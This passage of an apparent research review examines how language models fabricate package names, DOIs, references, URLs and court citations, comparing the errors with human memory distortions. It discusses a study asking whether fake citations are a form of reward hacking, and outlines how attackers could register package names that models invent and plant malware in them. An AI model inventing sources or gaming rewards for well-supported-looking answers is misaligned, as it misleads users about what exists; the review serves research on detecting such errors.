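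Across 11 models, induced fabrication was nearly twice as common as natural fabrication, though the researchers caution that they made far fewer attempts to induce it. They count a package as nonexistent if somebody registered it only after the model's training ended. This rule makes sense for a memory test, because the model could not have learned the name, but such a package may well work for a user today.

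In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, 300 programming requests that ranged from routine tasks to bait. Some bait prompts named invented packages, while others encouraged the model to invent one, for instance by asking for the newest and most capable library for a task. When a detector flagged a suspicious package name, the model had to try again once. After the retry, flagged names remained in 0–10% of responses to routine prompts and 40–73% of responses to bait.

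About half of the flagged names exist on PyPI, the main registry of Python packages, so these figures are not rates of fabrication. The name flagged most often was `pil`, with 36 of 179 flags. Correct code for the image library Pillow imports it as `PIL`, which differs only in capitalization, so many of the flags may be the detector's mistakes. Bait probably increases fabrication, but it is unclear by how much.

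The model also adopted invented names less often than the range suggests. Ten prompts named a specific invented package, and the model used only one of those names, `ultrarag`, as given. For three others it switched to a similar name, such as `fastvector` for `fastvectorai`, and for the remaining six it offered real packages instead.

### Absent and overridden knowledge

A model may give a false answer because it never stored the right one, or because something else overrode it. In October 2026, Kim, Gal and colleagues proposed telling these cases apart by re-asking questions that the model got wrong (*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*). They reword each question without adding hints, and vary the instructions and the randomness of the output.

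If any version of the question produces the right answer, they call the original error a semantic illusion, because the model had the knowledge but failed to apply it. If every answer is wrong and confident, they call the error a confabulation, and the model probably lacks the knowledge or can't retrieve it. If the model never answers correctly but expresses doubt at least once, they classify the question as expressed uncertainty. The term semantic illusion comes from research on people, many of whom answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although they know it was Noah.

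Kim and colleagues tried the method on trivia questions with Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. About ten rewordings were enough for fairly stable labels. Of the questions the models got wrong, 62% were labelled semantic illusions, 36% confabulations and 2% uncertainty. When the researchers added an instruction allowing "I don't know", confabulations fell to 4% and uncertainty rose to 32%, while semantic illusions stayed about the same. The models could apparently detect many of the gaps in their knowledge, which is consistent with the signals for unknown names that Ferrando and colleagues found.

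Semantic illusions were also easier to fix than confabulations. Seven existing methods that use a model's uncertainty corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions they flagged, but only 4% of the confabulations.

By this criterion, Opus 4.8's mistake about *Seinfeld* is a semantic illusion, because the model named Jerry in 179 of 180 attempts when asked plainly who took the test. Sonnet 4.6 never named Jerry in 36 attempts at the plain question, so it probably lacked the fact.

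A weakness of the method is that it counts a single right answer as knowledge. Gemma answered the median question in the semantic illusion group correctly in only 17% of the rewordings, and Llama in 13%, so some of the right answers may have been lucky guesses. Guessing matters even more for identifiers. In the earlier example of Chang and Brainerd's DOI, a model with no memory of it still has a 30% chance of writing the right year. In ten independent attempts, it would get the year right at least once 97% of the time, but the last three digits, given the right year, only about 4% of the time. The test is therefore informative about arbitrary slots, but for a slot that follows a pattern, the model has to be compared with a good guesser.

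### A lure test for identifiers

A test of whether schemas distort a model's memory for identifiers needs items that vary independently in whether they exist and whether they are typical. None of these studies includes all four combinations. Jung and Gonen come closest by comparing nonexistent names with rare and common real ones. They found that a model's tendency to decline nonexistent names correlated much more strongly with its tendency to decline rare names (0.78) than common ones (0.31). This result concerns familiarity rather than typicality, because a rare name can still be typical in form.

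The recognition version of the test presents one identifier at a time, and the model classifies it as genuine or not. The table uses DOIs from the *Journal of Memory and Language* and invented results for two imaginary models, with 100 items in each cell.

| Item | Example | "Genuine" responses, model A | "Genuine" responses, model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real, typical | 10.1016/j.jml.2020.104210 | 90 | 80 |
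| Real, atypical | 10.1016/S0749-596X(02)00013-X | 70 | 14 |
| Nonexistent, typical | The usual pattern with a number no article has | 60 | 60 |
| Nonexistent, atypical | The older pattern with a number no article has | 10 | 10 |

Both models accept 60 typical false DOIs and only 10 atypical ones, a difference that any system biased toward common strings would show. The models differ in their responses to real DOIs. Model A distinguishes real DOIs from false ones better when they are atypical (d′ = 1.81) than when they are typical (d′ = 1.03), as people often do with unusual objects. Model B's d′ falls from 0.59 for typical DOIs to 0.20 for atypical ones, as expected of a system that has mostly learned which strings are common.

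A difference as large as model A's would arise by chance about once in a hundred tests with 100 items per cell, but would be well within ordinary sampling error with 25. A single famous example, like the *Seinfeld* episode, cannot settle the question.

The comparison is fair only if the typical and atypical real items appeared equally often in training. Otherwise it may measure rarity instead of typicality. Researchers can count occurrences if they use a model with public training data, such as OLMo-7B, which was trained on Dolma, the collection that Jung and Gonen searched. The items should also have similar lengths in tokens, since a model has more chances to make an error in a longer string.

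String probability is harder to control, because typical strings are more probable almost by definition. Researchers can't equalise it across typical and atypical items without removing the difference they want to study, but they can match the real and false items within each type. They should take the probabilities from another model that has never seen the items, since a model that has memorised a real DOI will assign it a higher probability.

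Researchers have to check that the false items do not exist. Searching a text collection is not enough for DOIs, because a genuine DOI may be missing from it, so they would have to query the registration system. They should query it again at the time of the test, in case somebody has since registered one of the false items.

A general tendency to say yes would raise acceptance in all four cells. Calculating d′ largely corrects for this. The researchers can also ask in half of the trials whether the identifier is invented, so that answering yes does not always mean accepting it. The wording should not presuppose that the identifier exists.

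A stricter version would train two copies of a small model on different sets of journals, so that the same false DOI would fit what one copy had learned but not what the other had. This is equivalent to testing a critical lure after its own list and after an unrelated one.

In the free-production version, the model receives a paper's title, authors, journal and year and must supply the DOI. Half of the papers are real and half are invented, and each half includes both typical and atypical papers. For an invented paper, the only right response is to abstain. For a real one, the researchers record whether the model gives the right DOI, another paper's DOI, a fabricated one or none, and they score each slot of the DOI separately. They also need to compare the model's answers in patterned slots with what a good guesser would write.

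Suppose model A produces 50 wrong DOIs for 100 real papers whose DOIs follow the older pattern, and 40 of the 50 are fabrications in the usual modern form. This clear drift towards the typical form could mean that the model never stored the older DOIs or that the usual pattern overrode them. To find out which, the researchers can show the model each of its 40 fabrications with the paper's details in a new conversation and ask whether the DOI is correct. They should do the same with typical false DOIs that the model did not write. If it rejects 75% of its own fabrications (30 of 40) but only 40% of the others, it probably had some knowledge of the right DOIs and failed to use it. If it rejects both at about the same rate, the knowledge was probably missing.

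## Errors in paper titles, authors and DOIs

Studies of ordinary reference lists lack the controls of a proper lure test, because the false items are whatever the models produce and the most typical papers are often also the best known. But researchers have now checked hundreds of thousands of these references, enough to show which parts of a reference models get wrong and what they put there instead.

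### Which fields fail

Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, asked nine models for references on 50 topics in computer science. They requested 5, 10 or 15 references at a time in each of eight citation styles, and collected about 108,000 references. The models were all open models from 2024 and 2025 with at most 32 billion parameters, and none could search the web. The researchers checked each field against OpenAlex, a public index of research papers, and had another model search the web in doubtful cases. Two experts reviewed 200 of the labels and agreed with 93% of them.

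The table gives the percentage of correct entries for six of the models when the researchers asked for 15 references.

| Model | Authors | Title | Year | Venue | DOI | Whole reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion parameters | 7.1 | 29.1 | 27.4 | 23.0 | 20.0 | 2.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 13.1 | 40.2 | 40.6 | 38.6 | 53.5 | 8.0 |
| Qwen3, 30 billion (chat version) | 9.1 | 34.4 | 33.8 | 25.9 | 20.2 | 3.1 |
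| Moonlight, 16 billion | 6.2 | 31.2 | 27.8 | 20.4 | 29.8 | 2.0 |
| Mistral Small, 24 billion | 8.2 | 34.1 | 33.6 | 25.5 | 20.4 | 1.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 3.4 | 10.9 | 21.5 | 12.5 | 6.4 | 0.4 |

Author lists were the least accurate field in all nine models, regardless of how many references the researchers requested. DOIs were the second least accurate in six models, as expected for strings with arbitrary digits. But the larger Qwen2.5 model got more DOIs right than titles or years, which a simple rule that arbitrary strings fail first can't explain.

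The checking procedure may partly explain why more DOIs than titles were scored as right. If a reference had a DOI, Chen and colleagues looked it up first. A real DOI that belonged to another paper would lead them to that paper, and they do not say whether they would then count the DOI as right. For the larger Qwen2.5 model, correct DOIs outnumber correct titles by 13 percentage points, so at least 13% of its references had a DOI scored as right but a title scored as wrong. Some of these may be small errors in a title's wording. Others are probably real DOIs attached to the wrong paper, which would not show that the model had recalled the arbitrary digits for the paper it named.

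The low scores for authors also depend on how author lists are scored. An author list is arbitrary too, since nobody can work out from a title who wrote the paper, and it has several names, each of which can be wrong. Chen and colleagues label each list right or wrong without stating how they treat one that is partly right. Suppose that one wrong name makes the list wrong, that a paper has five authors, and that a model gets each name right two times in three. If the names are independent, it would get the whole list right (2/3)⁵ of the time, or 13%, which is what the larger Qwen2.5 model scored. Authors would then be that model's best field if each name were scored separately. In practice, one wrong name probably makes the others less reliable, so the true accuracy per name could be a good deal lower than two in three.

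Citation style made no significant difference, with gaps of less than four percentage points between the best and worst styles. However, the models had to put every reference into the same five labelled fields whichever style the prompt named, so the style could change little in the output.

The chat version of Qwen3 got fewer titles right when asked for more references: 55% for five, 43% for ten and 34% for fifteen. Across the models, the first two references in a list were clearly more accurate than the rest, presumably because models start with the papers they have learned best.

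The ranking of fields by accuracy changes again when the prompt names the paper. Rao and Callison-Burch tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash this way, with web search. The models got 83.6% of fields right but only 50.9% of references entirely right. *MuninAI* (2026), which describes a research assistant program, notes that the DOI was consistently the worst field in that test. The models could copy the title from the prompt but had to find the DOI online or recall it. In Chen and colleagues' test, the models had to choose the paper and supply every field from memory.

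A published paper can also contain the reverse error. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of research on computing education, describes a reference that has the correct title, venue and DOI but credits the paper to prominent scholars in the field who did not write it. A person or a language model could produce this error by copying the DOI's arbitrary digits from a web page and filling in the authors from memory.

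### Recent papers

In *GHOSTCITE*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models released between December 2024 and September 2025. They requested about 375,000 references in 40 areas of computer science and received 331,809 that their software could read. They searched for each title and counted the reference as fabricated if no real title was at least 90% similar. By that measure, 50% of the references were fabricated. The rate was 14% for DeepSeek's V3.1, 22% for Claude Sonnet 4, 51% for GPT-5 and 95% for Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B.

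These rates come from models that were not allowed to abstain, because the prompt required an exact number of "realistic and credible references" and did not allow an empty list. The titles-only check also passes any reference with a real title and false authors, an error Chen and colleagues found to be very common.

Xu and colleagues switched on web search and step-by-step reasoning in half of the runs. The average fabrication rate barely changed, from 52.7% without them to 54.8% with them, but GPT-5's rose from 43% to 59%. The researchers reached the models through an outside service and caution that its settings may not have activated each company's own search tools. The results are therefore weak evidence about search and probably describe what models do from memory.

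The average fabrication rate across the models ranged from 29% for research on computation and language to 80% for research on digital libraries. The models were probably trained on far more text about the first subject, so the difference fits Niimi's finding that accuracy rises with citation counts. Every reference that Grok 4 Fast gave for artificial intelligence was false. The researchers found that it had combined parts of example papers in the prompt to make most of them, so models can evidently recombine genuine parts even when the prompt contains the originals.

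Xu and colleagues also sorted the references by the publication year the models gave. Among those dated 2000, 28% were fabricated, and the share rose steadily to 99% for 2025. At least two processes could produce this rise. The first is that models can recall few real recent papers, because their training data contains less about them and nothing about papers that appeared after training. The second, unlike the first, is a drift towards a typical value, in which a model that invents a paper gives it a recent year because recent years are the most common in reference lists.

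The rate for a given year is the number of invented papers divided by all the papers the models dated to that year. It rises if there are more invented papers or fewer real ones, so the rate alone can't show which happened. Real references became scarcer after 2020, so missing knowledge explains at least part of the rise.

In *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026) asked four models without web search (Claude Sonnet, GPT-4o and two small open models from 2024) to support answers to 144 questions with references. When the prompt restricted the references to recent years, usually a window of about five years ending in 2025, the share that the researchers could confirm as real fell from 38% to 12% for Claude Sonnet and from 24% to 2% for GPT-4o. Fewer than 3% of the references broke the date limit. Because the prompt set the years, the models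 could not drift towards recent ones on their own, yet most of their references still could not be confirmed. This suggests that recent references fail mainly because the models lack knowledge of recent papers.

In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) found the same tendency in ten small and mid-sized models without web search, including GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.5. Naser could not confirm 74% of the references when asking for recent work, compared with 55% when asking for classic work. All ten models did worse on recent work.

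Both figures are higher than Naser's overall rates for most of the models, which range from 11% for GPT-5-mini to 57% for Haiku 4.5. The overall rates apparently include a task in which the model only had to choose papers from a list in the prompt, so they understate how often these models make errors when they cite from memory.

### The effect of asking

Ten models produced no fabricated references in 3,030 responses to prompts that told them not to cite any papers. Naser also concludes from this that models fabricate references only when someone asks for them, but the result shows only that the models followed the instruction.

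*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, November 2026) provides better evidence. This preregistered study put 900 questions about law, science and medicine to open models with 8 to 72 billion parameters, comparing base models with versions later trained as assistants. Asking for citations raised fabrication much more in the assistants than in the base models, by 48 percentage points in the main analysis. Asking for a longer answer without citations had a smaller effect, so length alone does not explain the result.

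Later training also raised the overall fabrication rate from 4.8% to 56.7%. Naboulsi suspected that training rewards answers that look well supported, and predicted that the rise would be largest in the conditions that most encouraged inventing a source, but it was not. Naboulsi calls the reward explanation possible but unproven, because a simple tendency to follow instructions would produce the same results.

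Chen and colleagues, by contrast, found almost no difference between the base and chat versions of Qwen3. When each was asked for fifteen references, 2.3% of the base version's and 3.1% of the chat version's were completely correct. The findings are compatible because they required every model to fill in a list. Later training seems to have changed how readily a model gives a reference more than how many references it can reproduce correctly.

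Walters and Wilder found in 2023 that 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's were fabricated, in an early and much-cited test that Naser recounts. Progress since then has been uneven. In Naser's test, the share of unconfirmed references fell from 45% for GPT-4o-mini to 11% for GPT-5-mini, but rose from 49% for Claude Haiku 3.5 to 57% for Haiku 4.5. The newest models in the studies in this section date from early 2026, so none of the results cover the leading models of late 2026.

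### How models assemble a false reference

Zhao, Tang and Qian read false and doubtful references by hand and found four recurring patterns. Some references pair a real journal or conference with a title it never published. Others combine surnames from the right field into an author list that matches no paper. Models also produce DOIs that look valid but do not resolve, and titles that closely paraphrase real ones.

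The mismatched venues and recombined surnames resemble human conjunction errors. The paraphrased titles resemble the errors fuzzy-trace theory predicts when people remember the gist but not the exact wording. The false DOIs keep only the format of a real DOI. The researchers give no counts, so their list shows that these errors occur but not which is most common.

*CiteAudit* (2026), which describes a test for reference-checking programs, divides false titles into narrower types. In one type, a related term replaces a technical term, much as people falsely recall *sleep* after hearing *bed* and *tired*. In another, an invented title fits the research area but isn't based on any particular paper.

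*The Growing Problem of Hallucinated Citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026), a feature in *Nature*, examines one invented reference from a 2025 experiment. The reference credits Schleider, Abel and Weisz with "Single-session interventions for mental health: Current status and future directions", in volume 18 of the *Annual Review of Clinical Psychology*, 2022. Schleider does study single-session interventions and has published with both co-authors. The volume number is plausible for the year, and the page numbers are plausible for the volume. The DOI begins like others from the journal but does not resolve. Every detail that a well-informed guesser could infer is correct or plausible, as the schema account predicts.

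The same article describes an error that drifted towards a typical value. Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist in Toulouse, found that a paper in a dental journal had cited a work attributed to him that he did not recognise. The title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021 and never formally published, but the reference gave the journal as *Nature*. A co-author of the dental paper traced the error to a language model's suggestion. Most cited papers have appeared in a journal, and the false reference named a very famous one.

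The preprint site arXiv gives each paper a number made up of two digits for the year, two for the month and a five-digit serial number. In *HalluCitation Matters* (2026), Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe list false references that they found in papers from language-processing conferences. One, dated 2021, has a number for March 2021 with the serial number 00123. Another, dated 2024, has a number for August 2024 with the serial number 01234. In both, the year digits match the stated year, but the arbitrary serial digits count upwards, like a placeholder. Two examples don't show how common this is, but an editor could easily search for such numbers.

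A wrong identifier can lead to a real work other than the one cited. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026), a re-audit of references in survey papers about AI, found 41 real works with faulty identifiers. Thirty of the identifiers belonged to a different work, and only five were unregistered DOIs. Most of the rest involved papers whose titles had changed. Dead links may make up a larger share of the errors in what models write, because authors and editors can catch a dead link more easily than a working link to the wrong paper. Some of the errors may also be human, since people sometimes paste in the wrong link.

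Naser tried to measure how closely false references resemble real ones. Naser scored each reference out of 100 for its match with the nearest real record, with 60 points for the title and 20 each for authors and year, and counted those below 80 as hallucinated. Of these, 58% scored between 65 and 79, 31% between 50 and 64, and 11% below 50. Naser infers that models mostly distort real references instead of inventing new ones.

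The conclusion is reasonable for the first group but uses the word "hallucinated" loosely. When Naser had another model check 75 references with scores of 65 to 79, it classified 71 as genuine, so most of that group are real papers with errors in the details. Counting them as real lowers the hallucination rates to between 9% and 24%, depending on the model. The middle group is harder to interpret, because a reference can reach 50 points if its title shares half its words with a real one and its year matches. Titles in the same field share many words, so some of these matches may be accidental.

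### False references in published papers

Many false references reach publication even though authors, reviewers and editors all have a chance to remove them. *HALLMARK* (2026) cites an audit by the company GPTZero that found fabricated references in 53 of the 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. Naddaf and Quill report that the share of papers with a suspect reference at three language-processing conferences rose from about 0.3% in 2024 to 2.6% in 2025.

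Naddaf and Quill's colleagues at *Nature* also worked with a company that screened more than 4,000 publications from 2025 across many subjects. They checked the 100 most suspicious by hand and found that 65 contained at least one reference to a work that did not seem to exist. If the rate of 65 in roughly 4,000 holds generally, over 110,000 publications from 2025 are affected. The true number is probably higher, since nobody checked the rest of the sample by hand.

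Some untraceable references do not come from language models. Xu and colleagues audited 56,381 papers from eight conferences and found invalid references in an average of 0.89% of papers from 2020 to 2024 and 1.61% in 2025. One paper from 2022, published before ChatGPT, cites a conference paper called "Heimdallr" that is not in the conference's proceedings. Another 16 papers cite a real paper on a method called AugMix under a false title, which the researchers traced to a website whose citation button supplies it. Attributing every untraceable reference to a language model would wrongly include both errors.

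*The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (2026) searched conference proceedings from 2021 and 2025 for references in which more than half of the listed authors had not written the cited paper. It found none in the 2021 proceedings and 46 in the 2025 proceedings, spread over 15 of 353 papers.

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea on a much larger scale. It examines 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from 2020 to 2025, drawn from the preprint collections arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN and from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical articles. Nobody knows which models the papers' authors used or whether those models could search the web.

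The researchers first searched for each title in two large indexes, which together contained 95.1% of them. They then removed websites and other non-academic sources, repaired titles that their software had misread, and looked for the rest on Google Scholar. Some references remained unmatched in every period, and their share was roughly stable until late 2022. The researchers treat that stable share as the ordinary rate of human mistakes and gaps in the indexes, and count only the excess as fabricated.

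Suppose 0.6% of references were unmatched before language models and 1.0% are unmatched now. Among a million new references, 10,000 have no match, and the method attributes 6,000 of these to ordinary causes and 4,000 to language models. It does not identify which references are the 4,000, so each unmatched reference has a 40% chance of being one of them.

In August 2025 the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN, which covers social science and law. Zhao and colleagues project about 147,000 fabricated references in these four collections for 2025. Fabricated references rose fastest from mid-2024, well after ChatGPT appeared, and the researchers suggest that tools that search the web and write citations automatically may have contributed.

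The method assumes that the baseline would have stayed the same without language models. If authors began citing more obscure sources, or if the indexes had not caught up with the newest papers, the estimated excess would be too high. It would also include real papers whose titles a model had altered while tidying a bibliography. But the researchers accepted a reference as real if Google Scholar showed several papers citing the same title, so an invented paper that had already spread would not be counted. Research areas whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing also had more excess references (a correlation of 0.44), which gives some independent support for the link with language models.

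Most affected papers contain only a few false references among many real ones. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to publication and estimate that 85% of the fabricated references remained in the published versions. Some fabricated references then get their own entries in Google Scholar. A model trained on those papers could learn a fabricated reference just as it learns a real one, and would be recalling it accurately if it later reproduced it.

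### Famous names in unusual teams

Zhao and colleagues also compared the authors named in fabricated references with those in real references from the same field and month. Because many unmatched references are ordinary errors, they used unmatched references from before language models to learn what ordinary errors look like, then estimated what the fabricated references in later mixtures look like. For example, if ordinary unmatched references list four authors on average, and a later mixture with 40% fabrications lists 3.6, the fabricated ones must average three, because 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 3 = 3.6.

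Author names in fabricated references were 22% less likely to match any real researcher's publication record, so many of the names are probably invented too. The researchers who did match had 69% more publications and 58% more citations than authors in comparable real references. Male names were also 6.4 percentage points more common.

A schema account predicts the preference for prolific authors. A model that has no memory of a paper's authors would produce names that suit the subject, and prolific authors' names occur most often near the subject's usual words. The preference for male names could arise in the same way if men are overrepresented among a field's most visible authors. However, the real references in the same papers also skewed towards prominent researchers, so models may favour famous names when suggesting both real and nonexistent papers. Less experienced authors, who cited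 more fabricated references in this study, may also cite famous people more often for reasons unrelated to the models.

Fabricated references also listed fewer authors than real ones, and they less often followed the convention in many sciences of listing the senior researcher last. The share of references whose last author had a stronger publication record than the first was 12 percentage points lower among fabricated references than among real ones.

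These results are hard to reconcile with a schema for scientific papers. Someone who fills gaps with what is usual should invent a team of the usual size and list the senior author last, but the errors here make the paper less typical.

A model that chooses names mainly by their association with the subject could produce both the famous names and the weaker tendency to list the senior author last. If the model ignored position altogether, the last author would be more senior than the first only about half the time. The most famous name is also often the most probable, so it may well come first. If this explanation is right, the model has learned who works in a field but makes less use of how research teams are organised.

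Abbreviation does not fully explain the shorter author lists, because Naser found "et al." in only 5% of the references classed as hallucinated, compared with 22% of verified ones. Some may be real lists with a few names missing, since many false references seem to derive from real papers. Bartlett's readers also left things out, but none of these studies asked researchers to write down author lists from memory, so nobody knows whether people would shorten them in the same way or remember to put the senior author last.

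## Errors in URLs, package names and court citations

If models fill in identifiers from general patterns, they should tend to get the predictable parts right and the arbitrary parts wrong. An invented URL should have a real domain and sensible folders but the wrong final code. An invented court citation should have a suitable court and a year that fits the volume, but a page number that belongs to another case. Package names have no arbitrary part, so an invented one should look plausible throughout, and different models should often produce the same one.

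### URLs

A URL is easy to test because a program can request the page. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested about 23,000 URLs that ten systems from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had cited in answers to 100 research tasks. Eight of the systems were chat models with web search, and two were deep research agents, which search and read in many steps before writing a long report.

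When a URL did not work, the researchers looked for it in the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's collection of saved web pages. They classed it as a dead link if the archive had a copy from any date, and as fabricated if it had none.

| System | URLs tested | Did not work | Fabricated | Dead links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% | 5.2% |
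| OpenAI's research agent | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2,433 | 5.4% | 4.6% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 5.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 296 | 7.4% | 7.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 402 | 8.7% | 8.7% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% | 0% |
| Gemini's research agent | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% | 5.2% |

Rao and colleagues describe their fabrication rates as lower bounds, which is doubtful because the archive does not have every page. A real page that disappeared before anyone saved it counts as fabricated, which makes the rates too high. Other errors make them too low. For example, some sites show an ordinary page for any address, so an invented URL there would seem to work.

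The researchers also conclude that research agents fabricate URLs more often than chat models with search (pooled rates of 10.7% and 4.8%). But nearly three quarters of the agents' URLs came from Gemini's agent, and OpenAI's agent had a lower rate than six of the eight chat models. The researchers suggest that an agent may blend patterns from several pages it has retrieved, and that OpenAI's agent may cite only pages it has opened. Blending would resemble a conjunction error, but nobody outside the companies can check how either agent produces its URLs.

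The four GPT chat models produced about 109 URLs that did not work, and the archive had no copy of any of them. Rao and colleagues take this as a sign that the models wrote these URLs without drawing on search results. That may be right, but a model working without search results would presumably also reproduce some URLs of real pages that have since disappeared. A fault in how the program looked up these models' URLs could also explain why it found no archived copies.

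Models that can search the web do not always do so. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) sent the same 1,000 prompts to models from four companies. GPT-5.3-chat searched the web for 14% of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 83%. Without a search, any URL has to come from the model's weights. In a 2025 medical study that Rao and colleagues cite, models without web access gave valid URLs only 40% to 70% of the time.

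In a second test, Rao and colleagues checked 168,021 URLs from three newer models in 32 fields. The share that did not work ranged from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone, it ranged from 4.0% in mathematics to 17.4% in medicine. These figures include dead links as well as invented URLs, so they don't show whether models invent more URLs in fields they know less well. Health organisations often reorganise their websites, which may account for much of the 17.4% in medicine.

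Rao and colleagues did not record whether the domain, the folders or the final code of a URL was wrong, so their study does not directly test the prediction about slots. Their follow-up with the three newer models offers indirect evidence. Between 4.9% and 16.0% of URLs failed under a rule that counts only "page not found" replies. A server has to exist to send that reply, so the domains in these URLs were real. A sample that the researchers retried in an ordinary browser suggests that only about 1% of URLs failed because no connection was possible. Domains therefore seem to be correct more often than the rest of the address, although many of the missing pages may once have existed, and a real domain can still be the wrong one.

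### Package names

Joseph Spracklen and colleagues published the first large study of invented package names in 2024. They had 16 models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code, and 19.7% of the packages the models recommended did not exist. The models invented 205,474 different names. On average, 5.2% of the packages recommended by commercial models were invented, compared with 21.7% for open models.

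Many of these names recurred too consistently to be random. Spracklen and colleagues took prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. About 43% of the names came back every time, while 39% never did. A name would keep coming back if the model gave it a much higher probability than any alternative, and would be unlikely to return if the model was choosing among many similar candidates.

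Most of the invented names were not slight misspellings of real ones, but nearly 9% of the false Python names belonged to real JavaScript packages. *PackMonitor* (2026), which describes a way to limit models to real package names, also counts names from another language's registry as hallucinations, since they do not work in the user's program. Because these packages exist, the error is closer to a failure of source monitoring, in which the model attributes a real name to the wrong registry, than to fabrication in the strict sense.

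In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave five models released between October 2025 and March 2026 the same ordinary programming questions, which were not designed to elicit fabricated names. The first version of the paper, from May, reported that 4.6% to 6.1% of the packages the models mentioned did not exist. In November, Churilov rechecked the names against the live registries and lowered the range to 3.6% to 5.0%.

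Names such as `dateutil` are correct for importing a package but not for installing it. The earlier versions counted them as fabricated, and removing them from that count was the largest correction. The table gives the corrected rates.

| Model | False Python packages | False JavaScript packages | Both languages | Responses with a false package | Responses without usable code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
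| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.4% | 2.0% | 3.6% | 2.3% | 1.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.1% | 1.7% | 4.1% | 2.8% | 18.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.6% | 2.7% | 4.8% | 3.4% | 8.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.5% | 2.9% | 4.8% | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.0% | 2.7% | 5.0% | 2.2% | 31.5% |

GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate of false packages per package mentioned but the lowest share of responses containing one, mainly because it so often gave no usable code. Churilov ran it at its lowest reasoning setting, which may have affected both figures.

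The best of these models does about as well as GPT-4 Turbo, the best model in the 2024 study, which had a rate of 3.6%. The main change is that DeepSeek, an open model, now does as well as the commercial ones. Small models still do much worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports an average rate of 24.7% for Python across eight models, some with fewer than two billion parameters. The smallest Qwen model invented nearly half of the packages it named.

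All five of the models Churilov tested invented more Python package names than JavaScript ones, the opposite of what Spracklen and colleagues had found. Churilov suggests that Python's mixed naming conventions allow more plausible wrong names. The reversal is a reason not to assume that any one pattern is permanent. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026), which extends this research to Rust, also notes that earlier studies found different patterns for different models, model sizes and languages.

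Of the 2,282 names that Churilov classed as invented, 104 appeared in the output of all five models. These 104 make up under 5% of the invented names but 42% of the false mentions (2,699 of 6,363). They resemble critical lures, which many people falsely recall after hearing the same word list. However, all five models answered the same prompts, so the wording may have led to some of the shared names.

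Churilov proposes two causes for the shared names. The first is that tutorials and forum posts often refer to a package by an informal name, and companies train their models on much the same web pages. The second is that models may extend a naming convention too far. For example, programmers load part of the Ember framework as `@ember/service`, but it comes only inside a larger package, so nobody can install it under that name. The first cause is closer to accurate memory of a misleading source, while the second is a schema error of the kind Bartlett described.

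Churilov found that 54 of the 104 shared names differ from a registered package by a single character, and 81 differ by at most two. These names could be corrupted memories of real ones, but a short string can also easily be this close to a real name by chance, because the registries contain about 857,000 Python names and 4.2 million JavaScript names. A comparison with random strings of the same length would show whether the shared names are closer to real ones than chance would produce.

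Package names that models repeatedly invent are a security risk because anyone can register an unused name, and the registries do not review new packages before publishing them. An attacker who learns that models keep suggesting a name could publish harmful code under it, and programmers who trusted the suggestion would install that code. The attack could reach more programmers if several models regularly suggested the name than if one model suggested it once.

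This has happened only rarely so far. Within about six months, people had registered 25 of the 2,282 names, and at least one of those packages contained malware. Some of the others may belong to researchers or to people who registered the names to keep attackers from using them. Churilov had accidentally left the list of 104 shared names public during that time, but outsiders registered only one of them, about the same proportion as for the unpublished names. The comparison was too small to rule out a moderate effect from the list being public.

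At least 23 of the names the models suggested had belonged to packages containing malware, which the registries later removed. A model may have learned such a name from text written while the package existed. Once someone registers an invented name, it is no longer a fabrication, so a program that checks only whether the package exists will accept it.

### Court citations

The parts of a court citation constrain one another more tightly than the parts of most identifiers. In *Mata v. Avianca*, 678 F. Supp. 3d 443 (S.D.N.Y. 2023), the reporter, or series of published decisions, is the *Federal Supplement* (F. Supp. 3d). The reporter limits which court it could be, because federal appeals courts have a separate series, the *Federal Reporter* (F.2d, F.3d and so on). Volumes appear in order, so the volume number nearly fixes the year. The volume and page together, here 678 and 443, identify one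 decision, and therefore its parties, exact court and date.

A writer who knows the usual patterns in court citations but not the particular case could make the reporter, volume, court and year consistent with one another. The page on which a case begins is arbitrary, so it can't be worked out from those patterns.

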